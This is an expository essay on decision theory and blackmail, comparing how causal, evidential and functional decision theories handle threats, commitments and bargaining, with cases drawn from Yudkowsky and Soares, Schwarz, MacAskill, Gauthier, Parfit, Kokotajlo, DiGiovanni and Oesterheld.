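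Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this doesn't help the owner with the letter, because an infallible predictor guarantees a link between the termites and the payment itself. However well she knows her own mind, the letter still means that she has termites if she refuses and doesn't if she pays. She pays even if she knows that she will. If she were certain of refusing, she would refuse, because she could not evaluate paying, but assuming that certainty amounts to giving her the right answer in advance.

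The defense works better against a fallible predictor who relies only on the owner's beliefs and desires. If she knew everything the predictor had relied on, she could work out the prediction, and from it whether she had termites. She would then learn nothing new by paying, so she would keep her $1,000. But few people know themselves as well as a very good predictor would.

Khan finds that self-knowledge does not make the two theories agree in Death in Damascus either. She examines a model by Simon Huttegger in which an agent learns about itself by noticing which option it is leaning toward as it deliberates. In Newcomb's problem, this leads an evidential agent to take both boxes, no matter how the details are specified. In Death in Damascus, the result depends on those details, and agreement with CDT requires further assumptions that Khan considers questionable.

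Isaacs and Levinstein offer a case against EDT that doesn't require an unusual predictor. John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, they show him a light that is 90% likely to be red if the coin landed tails and 90% likely to be green if heads. When he sees red, he can pay $1 to make the light red in any later round, whatever the coin showed. They erase his memory between rounds, and he is sure he always responds to a red light the same way.

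John sees a red light. If he does not pay, he should be 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he does pay, he may already have rigged the light he is looking at, which would make it weaker evidence, so his confidence should be between 50% and 90%. If John follows evidential decision theory, he therefore pays to make his evidence less reliable, though this does nothing to prevent the torture.

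Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that the argument depends on a disputed question about how people should update their beliefs when they don't know what time it is. On one view, paying would not make John less confident that he will be tortured. They also think requiring choices to be ratifiable would probably stop him from paying, but they reject that requirement because it sometimes rules out every option.

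### What evidentialists can reply

If the researcher is never wrong, every system that receives her letter and pays loses $100 million, while every one that receives it and refuses loses $150 million. An evidential decision theorist can cite this as a reason to pay, but the comparison leaves out all the systems that never hear from her because they would refuse. When evidentialists argue for taking one box, they compare everyone who meets the predictor, and by that standard refusing is better by $99.6 million.

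Some evidentialists question whether cases like these make sense. In *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’*, Ahmed and Price (2012) argue that Frank Arntzenius's example, in which evidential agents predictably do worse, is "subtly incoherent". Evidential Blackmail seems harder to dismiss in this way, because a researcher with a program's source code and some private information could carry it out.

Another reply applies if the researcher predicts the system by running a copy of it, because a system that reads the letter then can't be sure it isn't the copy. Suppose she runs one copy and always shows it the letter, and the system thinks it is equally likely to be any of the possible readers. Refusing would then imply only about a 0.8% chance of a scandal, so even an ordinary evidential system would refuse. This reply doesn't help against a researcher who can predict the system without running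 a copy that thinks as it does.

The best reply is that an evidential agent should choose its policy before it looks at the letter, as updateless EDT requires. Before the letter is read, refusing is good news, because it means an average loss of $0.6 million instead of $100.2 million. An ordinary evidential system would agree before the letter arrived, and would pay up to $99.6 million to bind itself to refuse. It would do so even if the researcher had already made her prediction, since binding itself would be evidence that she had predicted a refusal. But this reply changes the theory, because under ordinary EDT a system that has read the letter should still pay.

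## Is it rational to refuse once the threat has been made?

An agent that follows functional decision theory and receives the letter in Mechanical Blackmail knows that the blackmailer has misjudged it. Refusing won't undo the blackmailer's prediction, and if nobody will ever threaten the agent again, it won't deter anyone either. The agent would lose $999,000 more by refusing than by paying, to follow a policy whose only purpose was to prevent the letter it has already received.

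### Schwarz's case for paying

Schwarz makes this objection with his case in which paying $1 would save the target from ruin. FDT recommends refusing because blackmailers rarely threaten people who would refuse. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant to someone who already faces the threat: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He calls the advice "insane", but admits that calling it insane is not much of an objection. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that paying is irrational, and neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

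He also disputes the claim that functional agents do better, because among targets who have received a threat, causal agents lose far less. He prefers to compare how theories perform across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them, and he thinks selfish causal agents generally do best by that test. He holds that a disposition to refuse can be worth having even though each refusal is irrational.

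FDT can also make an agent give up money when nobody is threatening it. Schwarz describes a case adapted from one suggested by a reader of his post. On Monday, Alice pays Fred $20. On Friday, she asks for $9 back. She can't take the money or harm him, but she convinces him that before paying him she had worked out what FDT would tell him to do on Friday. If it had told him to keep the money, she would have paid him only $10. If Fred follows FDT, he compares ending up with $11 to ending up with $10 and hands over the $9, even though he already has the $20.

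This is the transparent version of Newcomb's problem with smaller sums, and leaving money behind looks less attractive without a million dollars in view. In practice, a dishonest Alice could also tell her story to anyone she had ever paid, because it is entirely about the past. A functional agent that believed such stories too readily would lose money to liars, while a causal agent could ignore them.

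In Schwarz's Procreation case, a man has children and is miserable because his father may have followed FDT. The case depends on another feature of the theory, which is that the man asks what would follow if FDT recommended remaining childless to everyone in his situation, including his father, rather than what would follow if he alone were disposed to do so. He therefore accepts a miserable life because of a choice his father made before he was born. One reader replied that it is unfair to compare him with a causal agent, because the causal agent chooses between a good life and a miserable one, while the functional agent chooses between a miserable life and none. But that description of the choice assumes FDT, since the man already exists whatever he decides.

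Yudkowsky and Soares answer objections of this kind by saying that an agent should choose from a "global perspective", asking what the entire universe would look like if its procedure returned something else. They accept that this may mean imagining a world without the letter, but deny that it is any more deluded than causal reasoning. A deterministic agent can only do one thing, yet a causal agent imagines doing another, just as a functional agent imagines its procedure returning another output. They argue that any principled objection to one kind of "control" applies to the other.

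Schwarz doubts that causal reasoning involves anything impossible. To imagine taking one box, he says, an agent imagines a world in which its decision procedure returns "one box". Causal reasoning also never requires the agent to imagine a world without the letter it has just read.

Another defense of FDT is that the problem never says whether the target is a real person or just the hypothetical person in the blackmailer's forecast. A target who refuses is probably the hypothetical one. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. His reply seems right unless the blackmailer forecasts by running a conscious copy of the target.

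### The bomb

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a case, called Bomb, that has no blackmailer. You are the last person in the universe and must take one of two open boxes. The left box holds a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated you to predict which box you would take, and would put a bomb in the left box only if she expected you to take the right one. She makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she expected you to take the right box, so she put the bomb in the left.

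Causal and evidential agents pay the $100. A functional agent reasons that if its procedure returned "left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen this and not placed the bomb. A policy of taking the left box saves $100 with a one in a trillion trillion risk of burning to death. It therefore takes the left box, unless it values its life at more than $100 trillion trillion.

MacAskill objects that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain what state the world is in and what each act would yield should choose the act that yields the most. He adds that one could state a similar principle for agents that are only nearly certain.

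Abram Demski replied that MacAskill's own description of the problem implies that other outcomes were possible. He thinks anyone who poses a decision problem should be able to say how agents come to face it, and should then judge a policy by its expected utility over the whole process. If a trillion trillion people who would take the left box went through the predictor's procedure, about one would burn and the others would each save $100.

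MacAskill had already argued against judging choices by what the agent believed beforehand. Suppose you thought you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. Your earlier beliefs favor avocado, yet you should obviously choose hummus. Demski replied that a policy can depend on what you learn. Even by your earlier beliefs, "choose whichever I turn out to like" is better than "choose avocado". This answers the sandwich example, but it doesn't help the person looking at the bomb, who already knows that she will die if she follows the policy.

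Another commenter noticed that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated person saw. If the simulation saw no bomb, it would have taken the left box, so a real person who sees a bomb can infer that the predictor made a mistake. A functional agent can then take the right box without affecting the forecast. If the simulation saw a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation. A purely selfish person would still take the right box, because a simulation that is about to end has nothing to lose. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* removes the ambiguity by stipulating that the predictor forecast what you would do on seeing a bomb and didn't need to simulate you, in which case the functional agent takes the left box and burns.

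*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* makes this seem less strange by replacing the predictor with a ransomware gang that can encrypt a company's data and demand $100. The gang loses out when it attacks a company that refuses to pay, so it attacks only those it expects to pay. A company that never pays is almost always safe. Once in a trillion trillion times, the gang misjudges such a company, which then loses its data. The essay calls this "the price of a policy". The comparison explains why someone might want a policy of never paying, but MacAskill can agree with that and still say that the company should pay once the gang has encrypted its data.

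Another of MacAskill's objections matters for any target who has to work out how a blackmailer made her forecast. Suppose a physical trait makes people take one box and also causes the million to be in it, through a process that involves no other agent. Under FDT, this is a mere correlation, so one should take both boxes. Now suppose that someone inspects the trait and fills the box accordingly. MacAskill presumes that a functional theorist would now take one box, and he asks why it should matter that the causal chain passes through another agent. He also doubts that there is any fact about whether two physical systems run the same algorithm. A foreign calculator might put a minus sign before every answer that ours shows without one. Whether it is doing different arithmetic or just using different notation depends on how we interpret the sign.

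*Pragmatic FDT* answers that the agent needs only a way to relabel one system's inputs and outputs to match the other's, as long as it can check the relabeling and gain from it. The two calculators pass this test, but the trait fails no matter who inspects it, because the agent can't find any way the trait would vary with its decision. The rule is clear, but to apply it, a target of blackmail would have to carry out a difficult investigation before the deadline.

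### What is a decision theory for?

MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have confused a criterion of rightness, which determines which acts are right, with a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing them. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but a player does better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out early, than by thinking only about checkmate. MacAskill takes CDT and EDT to be criteria of rightness for acts, while most of the arguments for FDT concern which procedure would serve an agent best over its life. He thinks the answer to that depends on the world, since in a world where people burned FDT agents at the stake, it would be better to be almost any other kind of agent.

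His alternative, "global" CDT, evaluates acts, characters and rules separately by their effects. On this view, it can be rational to become a person who refuses blackmailers even though each refusal is a mistake.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* accepts much of this diagnosis and tries to keep FDT's advice. It proposes making one general commitment now, to act in every future case in whatever way it would have been good to commit to beforehand. Someone who keeps this commitment refuses the blackmailer and takes the bomb, as a functional agent would, but does so out of something like loyalty to their past self, without claiming that either act is rational. The essay concedes that it is an empirical question whether anyone could remain loyal while looking at a live bomb.

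The two sides disagree about more than the word "rational", because they give different advice to a target that has made no commitment and is holding a letter. The target should pay according to MacAskill's theory and refuse according to FDT. *Pragmatic FDT* comes close to treating the dispute as verbal, saying that critics judge the branch and defenders judge the policy. The compromise may also be psychologically impossible. If an agent believes that refusing will be irrational when the time comes, and it generally does what it believes to be rational, it is unclear how it could acquire the disposition to refuse.

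### Deterrence, toxin and coconuts

Philosophers faced this question during the Cold War. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Gregory Kavka describes a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. It must really intend to retaliate, because spies or leaks would probably expose a bluff. Yet it recognizes that if the attack came anyway, it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Kavka concludes that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to act on.

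Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983, removes war and morality from the problem. You win a fortune if you intend at midnight to drink a mild poison the next day, whether or not you then drink it. Kavka argued that a rational person couldn't form the intention, because they would know at midnight that they would have no reason to drink. David Gauthier replied that a person who has formed the intention should drink, because drinking is part of the best course of action compatible with having formed it.

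Gerald Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, sorted the participants in the deterrence debate by whether they thought carrying out a threat needs a separate justification from making it. Kavka and David Lewis held that it does. Gauthier held that if it is rational to make the threat, carrying it out needs no further justification, and Dworkin took a similar view about whether threats are morally legitimate. Lewis's position fits his defense of two-boxing, since in both cases he judged an act separately from the benefits of being disposed to perform it.

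Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, defended his view with a story adapted from Hume. My crops ripen next week and yours a week later. You will help me only if I sincerely assure you that I will help you in return, and you are a good judge of sincerity. But I am about to sell my farm and retire to Florida, so once you have helped me I will gain nothing by helping you. If I choose each act by its consequences from that moment on, I can't sincerely give the assurance, and we both harvest alone. Gauthier concluded that I have misunderstood my reasons, because someone who aims to make their life go well should choose among whole courses of action, and my best course is to give the assurance and honor it.

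By then he had stopped treating threats and assurances alike. According to Duncan MacIntosh, one of Gauthier's conditions in 1994 was that it is never rational to act on an intention if you expect this to leave you worse off than if you had never formed it. Honoring the assurance passes, because harvesting together and returning the favor is better than harvesting alone. Carrying out a failed threat usually doesn't pass. Nor does refusing in Mechanical Blackmail, because an agent that had never intended to refuse would have lost only $1,000. Gauthier's later view therefore differs from both CDT and FDT when we apply it to the blackmailer and to Parfit's driver in the desert:

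| View | Once the letter has arrived | Once safe in the city |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, as Schwarz and MacAskill defend it | Pay the blackmailer | Keep the driver's money |
| Gauthier's early view | Refuse | Pay the driver |
| Gauthier's 1994 view | Pay the blackmailer | Pay the driver |
| FDT, with a good enough predictor | Refuse | Pay the driver |

Many people's intuitions probably match the third row, but Parfit argued that it is unstable. His main example, which restates an argument from *Reasons and Persons*, is a desert island where one person fulfills threats and the other ignores them. Gauthier at first accepted that the threat-ignorer should refuse to hand over the coconut, even though the bomb would then kill them both. He later said that nobody has to stick to a disposition that has made their life worse.

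Parfit then changed the story so that ignoring threats had once saved the victim's life. The disposition has now done more good than harm, so Gauthier's revised view again tells the victim to die over a coconut, even if rescuers have just landed on the beach. The same happens in Mechanical Blackmail. If a reputation for refusing had already spared the target 1,000 demands of $1,000, the target could refuse now and still be better off than if it had never acquired that reputation, so the revised view tells it to refuse. It is odd that the right answer should depend on how many blackmailers stayed away in the past.

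Gauthier could say instead that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is useful. That would save the victim, but the passenger's disposition to pay stops being useful once the passenger reaches the city. Gauthier would then lose the argument for keeping promises that his theory was meant to provide.

Parfit also returned to the man who takes a drug that makes him insane so that a robber can't threaten him. Suppose the robber saw him take it and needs no further proof. If the man then burns his own manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, Gauthier's view implies that his act is rational, because it results from a useful disposition. FDT doesn't imply this, because it evaluates each output separately and burning the manuscripts does nothing to drive the robber away.

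Gauthier also argued that people who believe retaliation would be irrational can't form the intention to retaliate, so they do better to believe that it would be rational. Parfit answered that a belief can be useful and false. In an early argument, Gauthier claimed that the ordinary self-interest theory tells us to adopt his theory instead. Parfit credits Shelly Kagan with the objection that if the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's is false, and if the ordinary theory is false, its advice about what to believe is no evidence for Gauthier's. The same objection applies to arguing for FDT on the grounds that agents who follow CDT would choose to abandon it. That fact may count against CDT, but it can't show that FDT is correct.

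### Blackmailers who threaten everyone

In Parfit's story, the threatener makes his threat about the coconut in "a momentary lapse". If he has stopped considering how his victim will respond, a policy of ignoring him can't prevent the threat, and even a victim who follows functional decision theory should hand over the coconut.

Suppose a threat would cause $100,000 of harm and the demand is $20,000. A share *s* of blackmailers threaten everyone, and the rest predict perfectly who would pay and threaten only those people. All of them carry out their threats if the target refuses. A target who always pays loses $20,000 per blackmailer, while one who always refuses loses an average of *s* × $100,000. Refusing is better only if *s* is below 20%.

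The limit is the demand divided by the harm, as it is for forecasting errors, and it applies to the two risks combined. If the forecasters wrongly threaten 5% of refusers, refusing stops being better once *s* reaches about 15.8%.

A target that can recognize indiscriminate blackmailers does better by paying only them. The forecasters foresee that it would refuse them and stay away. The table gives the target's average loss per blackmailer when the forecasters make no mistakes:

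| Share who threaten everyone | Always refuse | Always pay | Pay only the indiscriminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5,000 | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| 15% | $15,000 | $20,000 | $3,000 |
| 20% | $20,000 | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| 30% | $30,000 | $20,000 | $6,000 |

The target can't rely on the letter alone to tell whether it came from an indiscriminate blackmailer or from a forecaster, who threatens only people predicted to pay. A target who refuses to pay can infer that any letter it receives came from an indiscriminate blackmailer. But if it paid for that reason, it would be paying everyone who sent a letter, and forecasters would send letters too. The target needs separate evidence, such as a record of the blackmailer threatening people who were known never to pay.

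### Why did the blackmailer stop forecasting?

A policy of paying only indiscriminate blackmailers gives other blackmailers a reason to become indiscriminate. A forecaster who now gets nothing from targets with this policy can collect $20,000 by visibly throwing away her forecasts and threatening everyone. The last column of the table leaves out this effect because it holds the share of indiscriminate blackmailers fixed.

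Suppose that 5% of blackmailers would threaten everyone no matter how targets behaved, and another 50% would start doing so if it were profitable. A target that pays all of these blackmailers loses 0.55 × $20,000 = $11,000 on average. If the target refused every blackmailer and the 50% foresaw this, they would have no reason to start, and the target would lose only 0.05 × $100,000 = $5,000. With these stakes, paying is better only if fewer than 20% of blackmailers would start threatening everyone when it became profitable.

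The target would do best to pay the original 5% and refuse the converts, for an average loss of $1,000. To do this, it has to ask why a blackmailer is indiscriminate. If she is spiteful, or has never understood that some people refuse, the target should pay, because its policy had no influence on her. If she gave up forecasting because she expected targets like this one to pay her for it, the target should refuse, because she based that decision on an earlier forecast of how the target treats people who claim not to forecast.

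The two kinds of blackmailer may send the same letters and carry out the same threats, so they differ only in their histories. A convert has good reason to hide hers. She could also hire someone who has always been indiscriminate, or build a machine that makes no predictions. The target should then consider why she chose that person or machine, since her choice may have depended on expecting the target to pay.

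Some blackmailers threaten everyone because enough people pay to make it profitable. One refusal has almost no effect on their profits, so the functional agent should pay unless many other targets reason as it does. If they do, their refusals may make the threats unprofitable, and each target should count that as a result of their shared decision procedure. The target must therefore estimate how many others reason as it does, as well as what the blackmailer was thinking when she changed her methods.

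A causal agent facing a single threat doesn't consider these questions. It pays the spiteful blackmailer and the strategic one alike, so neither has to disguise her reasons. The functional agent can save money by telling them apart, but if it refuses a spiteful blackmailer because it mistakes her for a strategic one, it loses $100,000 instead of $20,000 and deters nobody.

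## What happens when both sides can commit to a bargaining policy?

An agent that wants to refuse threats but accept good offers has to tell them apart. This is easy with the Baron's letters, because publishing them would hurt him too and would serve only to punish the Countess for not paying. It is harder in another of Armstrong's stories about the couple. The Countess owns the left winged sandal of the god Hermes, which is nearly worthless without the right one. The Baron has no use for the right sandal, but he plans to buy it from a shop and sell it to her at an inflated price. If he didn't, she would buy it from the shop herself. Like a blackmailer, he goes to trouble only to get her money, and she would rather he didn't.

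The Baron eventually has to have a new sandal made, which costs him 19.98 pieces of silver. He commits to accepting no less than 20, and orders an assistant to kill his prize kangaroo if he doesn't get that price. This could be blackmail, or he could just be a merchant who won't sell at a loss.

### Threats, offers and defaults

In *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, Vladimir Nesov says that we distinguish blackmail from trade by comparing each with a default, which is roughly what would have happened if the other party had done nothing. A blackmailer's target has to choose between two outcomes that are both worse than the default, whereas an ordinary trade offers one that is better. But payoffs don't show which outcome is the default. By the time the target hears the demand, the other party has already acted, and the outcome in which it did nothing is no longer available. Nesov suspects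 that "blackmail" is not a simple property of a situation, and that we use the word when we have already concluded, by a process we don't understand, that we shouldn't cooperate.

People often disagree about the default. One reader gave the example of a firefighters' strike, in which the city and the union each accuse the other of endangering the public. Another reader proposed that the default is whatever the other party would do if it thought you couldn't respond to incentives. By this test, the Baron's price is a threat, because he would have left the sandal in the shop if he had thought that. If someone asks you for $1,000 to save a drowning child, that is a threat if he would otherwise save the child for free, and an offer if he would otherwise let the child drown. The same reader noted that people could turn their threats into offers by making themselves crueler.

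A third suggestion was to ask what paying would encourage. People will dig up secrets if they expect to profit from blackmail, and stock things you want if they expect to profit from trade. This test compares policies, as functional decision theory does, and gives a sensible answer about the sandal. If the Countess would have found the shop herself, paying the Baron only encourages him to get there before her, but if she would never have found it, he has done her a service.

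### How a threat changes the split

The default also affects how much each side gets. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that two bargainers should choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains, where each side's gain is how much more it gets than it would if they failed to agree. Suppose they are dividing $100, value every dollar equally, and would both get nothing without a deal. If one takes *x* dollars, the product is *x*(100 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 50, so they split the money evenly.

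Now suppose one party arranges for a failure to agree to cost it $10 and the other party $50. The product becomes (*x* + 10)(150 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 70. The threatener gets $70 and the target $30, and each is $80 better off than if they had failed to agree. The threatener doesn't lose the $10 if they reach a deal, so under Nash's formula a credible threat is profitable whenever it would hurt the target more than the threatener.

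The target can make the same threat in return. Failing to agree would then cost each of them $60, and the formula gives an even split again. Neither has gained anything from the threats, and the outcome if they don't agree is now much worse.

An agent that ignores threats would measure its gains from zero and hold out for $50. But failure might cost the two parties $10 and $50 for reasons that neither arranged, such as a lease that only one of them has signed. Then 70–30 is Nash's solution without any threat, so the agent has to know why failure would be costly as well as how much it would cost.

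### When both sides bind themselves

Suppose that either party can bind itself to demand $70 before they meet, and that two parties who haven't done so split the money evenly. The table gives your payoff first:

| | Other party waits | Other party demands $70 |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | $50, $50 | $30, $70 |
| You demand $70 | $70, $30 | $0, $0 |

Someone who learns of the other's demand before committing does best to accept $30. If both commit before learning what the other demands, their demands total $140 and they get nothing, like Schelling's buyer and seller whose binding letters cross in the mail.

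Let *q* be the probability that the other party has bound itself. Binding yourself to demand $70 is worth 70(1 − *q*) on average, and waiting is worth 50 − 20*q*, so binding yourself is better if *q* is below 40%. An outcome where one party demands $70 and the other waits would be stable, but nothing in the game determines which should do which. If they have no way to assign the roles, the only equilibrium is for each to bind itself 40% of the time. They then clash 16% of the time, and each averages $42 instead of the $50 they would each get if both waited.

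Daniel Kokotajlo describes this situation in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) and argues that agents who choose only by expected consequences are both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone they expect to give in, and they give in to anyone who has already made a credible commitment. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has done. An agent loses its chance only when it learns of the other's commitment, so who commits first doesn't matter in itself. The Baron had an epistemic advantage because the Countess took his policy as fixed, and here both sides are trying to get that advantage.

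The race also gives agents a reason to commit before they have thought carefully. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying. One counts any demand above Nash's solution as bullying, while the other sets the limit by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Because their standards differ, they go to war when they meet years later.

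The two standards can conflict. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing $100, and Ben has no use for more than $60. Nash's solution is still $50 each. By the other standard, each should get the same percentage of the most they could use, so Ann should get $62.50 and Ben $37.50, or 62.5% each. If Ann insists on $62.50 and Ben on $50, their demands total $112.50 and they can't agree, although each is following a respectable theory of fairness.

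Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents might not foresee this and could make bad commitments, because they would be committing early, when they knew less than they would later. He describes a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks us to imagine that she could have bound herself to do it. He published these views tentatively.

A similar clash can happen even if both parties intend to check on each other first. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If verifying the other's commitment takes time, both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done so.

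### Ignoring threats and answering offers

Yudkowsky thinks rational agents should stay out of such races by being unresponsive to threats. *Game theory of “Nuclear Prisoner’s Dilemma”* quotes him at length on the prisoner's dilemma with nuclear weapons, in which either player can choose to leave both with −100. He points out that nobody in this game would threaten a rock the way Armstrong's Baron threatened the Countess, because the threat's only purpose is to change how the other player responds. An agent that does worse than a rock could do as well as one by behaving like it, unless someone is willing to accept a loss to punish the way the agent makes decisions.

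A rock is immune to threats, but it also can't accept a good offer. Yudkowsky therefore wants an agent that would move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation if the other player offered to do the same, but would never cooperate because of a nuclear threat.

The person who posted the passage objected that an extorter might have a good reason to bomb rocks. If refusing worked, other victims would start refusing too, so bombing the occasional rock could be worthwhile to keep them obedient. Armstrong makes a similar point in *Blackmail, continued* about American prosecutors who threaten defendants with enormous sentences to get them to plead guilty. Prosecutors sometimes have to carry out the threat against someone who refuses to keep it believable, and they may make an example of a defendant known to refuse.

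As with the Baron's series of lovers, an extorter can gain from punishing a refuser if it keeps enough other victims paying. He might therefore not spare refusers even if he could recognize them. One of Armstrong's readers observed that if he did spare them, the other victims would have to understand why, or they might conclude that anyone could refuse safely.

As with blackmailers who threaten everyone, refusing is worthwhile only if extorters who ignore the agent's policy are rare enough. Another reader, replying to the original post, put the limit at about 7.3% of opponents, assuming that mutual cooperation is worth 10 to each player and giving in to extortion is worth 2. The reader thought that opponents who extort by nature would be much rarer than that. Someone else asked whether to count extorters who expect most opponents to give in and accept the risk of an occasional nuclear war.

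### Refusing just often enough

Another problem with refusing every unfair demand is that when the two sides honestly disagree about what is fair, both get nothing. Yudkowsky's remedy is to refuse unfair offers at random, just often enough to make them unprofitable. *Ultimatum Game* (2016) explains this with a standard game in which a proposer offers a responder part of $10. If the responder accepts, they split the money that way; otherwise, both get nothing.

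A causal responder accepts $1 because it is better than nothing. An evidential responder does too, because once it has heard the offer, refusing would only be bad news. A proposer who knows this offers $1. A functional responder that would predictably reject anything below $9 gets an offer of $9 from a causal proposer, who foresees the rejection. When both are functional agents, each would like its own policy to be the one the other takes as given. Yudkowsky calls this "precommitment warfare" and wrote that nobody had derived a formal solution.

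His informal proposal starts with a responder who thinks $5 is fair. It accepts any offer of $5 or more, and accepts a lower offer of *q* dollars with probability (5/(10 − *q*))^1.01:

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | $1.24 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

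If the exponent were exactly 1, the proposer would average $5 whatever it offered. The extra 0.01 makes its average fall slightly as it offers less. So a greedy proposer gains nothing by offering $4, but one that thinks $4 is fair still gets a deal five times out of six.

A proposer can treat a greedy responder the same way. If a robot accepts only $9 or more, Yudkowsky would offer it $9 at most 55% of the time, so that its designer gains nothing by making it stubborn. He makes an exception for natural features of the world. For example, it would be foolish to refuse a field's harvest because the amount of grain was unfair.

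The method also works against the Baron, whose threat to reveal the affair is unprofitable if the Countess refuses more than about 9.1% of the time. If she refuses 10% of the time and he threatens her anyway, she loses 19 units on average, compared with 100 if she always refused. But the method only works if the Baron knows her policy before he commits himself and believes that she would really refuse.

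The right rate of refusal also depends on how other responders behave. Yudkowsky considers a responder who accepts $3 offers 70% of the time, which gives the proposer an average of $4.90. Other responders, called "doves", accept them 90% of the time, which gives the proposer an average of $6.30. If the proposer can't tell them apart and more than one responder in 14 is a dove, offering $3 is more profitable than offering $5. The other responders would then have to refuse more often to make $3 offers unprofitable again.

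An earlier version of the idea, which Yudkowsky published in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), doesn't need randomness. Two players face four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and will get 8 each if they never cooperate. One thinks 12–12 is the fair result, and the other thinks 11–13 is. Yudkowsky suggests they could settle on something like 10–11. Each then gets less than it thinks fair but more than 8, and neither gains by having a self-serving idea of fairness.

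In the comments, Armstrong proposed giving each player what the other thinks it deserves, which would be 11–12, better for both than 10–11. But each player's payoff would then depend only on the other's idea of fairness. Other readers objected that either player could therefore threaten to lower its estimate of what the other deserves without losing anything itself. Wasting a little of the total gives both players a reason to be honest.

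### Does a better decision theory settle the split?

Anthony DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that such policies solve the bargaining problem only if nearly all capable bargainers use the same kind of policy and agree about what is fair, or if the other party chooses its policy in response to yours. He finds neither assumption plausible. You fixed your policy without looking at the other party's so that they couldn't exploit you, and they have the same reason not to look at yours.

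Updateless agents face this problem too. Each chooses its policy without using what it has learned about the other's demand, because using it would weaken its position. In effect they are playing Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Each should keep going if it expected, before learning anything, that the other would swerve. But their initial expectations may differ, so both may keep going and crash.

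Functional agents' procedures may not return the same fair demand because, as DiGiovanni points out, agents can follow the same decision theory without sharing a decision procedure. They may model the situation differently, notice different evidence about each other, or take different shortcuts because exact calculation is too hard. Experience may not make them more alike, because the best way to bargain depends on whom you bargain with, and different agents will have met different opponents.

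He also doubts that everyone would agree to a procedure like the one from 2013, in which each side makes a series of offers that are worse for both. One party may be confident that the other will back down, and may not much mind a fight. If the confident party joins the procedure, the other no longer has to fear the worst outcome and may demand more, so the confident party stays out. The other could promise not to raise its demands, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded otherwise.

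DiGiovanni's argument is about what can be guaranteed, and he expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict. Fair demands are safer because more kinds of agents accept them. Yudkowsky's method also limits the damage when only one side is stubborn, since a responder who faces an inflexible demand for $6 out of $10 still makes a deal 83% of the time. It can't help two agents who have both already committed to taking $7 of the $10.

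### Programs that read each other

Computer programs can sometimes make their commitments depend on each other, so that neither has to commit blindly. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma in which each player can either give itself $1 or give the other player $3. They get $1 each if both are selfish and $3 each if both are generous. Each player submits a program to choose for it, and each program can read the other's source code before acting.

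One program that works is "if the other program is identical to this one, be generous; otherwise, be selfish". If both players submit it, they get $3 each. A player who submits anything else makes the other player's program selfish, and so gets at most $1. Submitting this program is therefore an equilibrium. A causal agent can use this method as easily as a functional one because, as DiGiovanni notes, the programs affect each other causally, by reading each other.

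The weakness is that the programs have to match exactly. An extra space is enough to prevent cooperation, and so is reordering the rule as "if the programs differ, be selfish; otherwise, be generous". Looser checks of the text can be easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls a tournament in which many programs looked for particular words in their opponents' code. He thinks the winner contained such words but defected anyway.

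Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) instead built programs that use mathematical logic to prove things about each other's behavior. These programs can cooperate without having the same code, and they never cooperate with an opponent that defects. Oesterheld has studied programs that simulate each other. All these methods require each side to see the code the other will actually run.

Even if the players can read each other's code perfectly, they may not know which deal to make. Two programs that split $100 evenly with copies of themselves and otherwise demand everything are in equilibrium, but so are two programs that split it 70–30. Game theorists have proved many such results, called folk theorems, which show that commitments can support any feasible outcome in which each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself alone. This helps in the prisoner's dilemma, where both players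 prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In bargaining, the players prefer different deals, so they still have to choose one even if they can enforce any of them.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Two parties who can't agree on a deal might still agree to make failure less harmful. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer call a change to how agents bargain a safe Pareto improvement if it is a Pareto improvement no matter how the agents would have bargained without it.

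Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken. Two players might reject a coin toss to decide who swerves, because each expects to win the real game. In this version Player 2 can also concede, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never normally do this, since swerving is always better. But the players can agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper and commit to act on what they have written:

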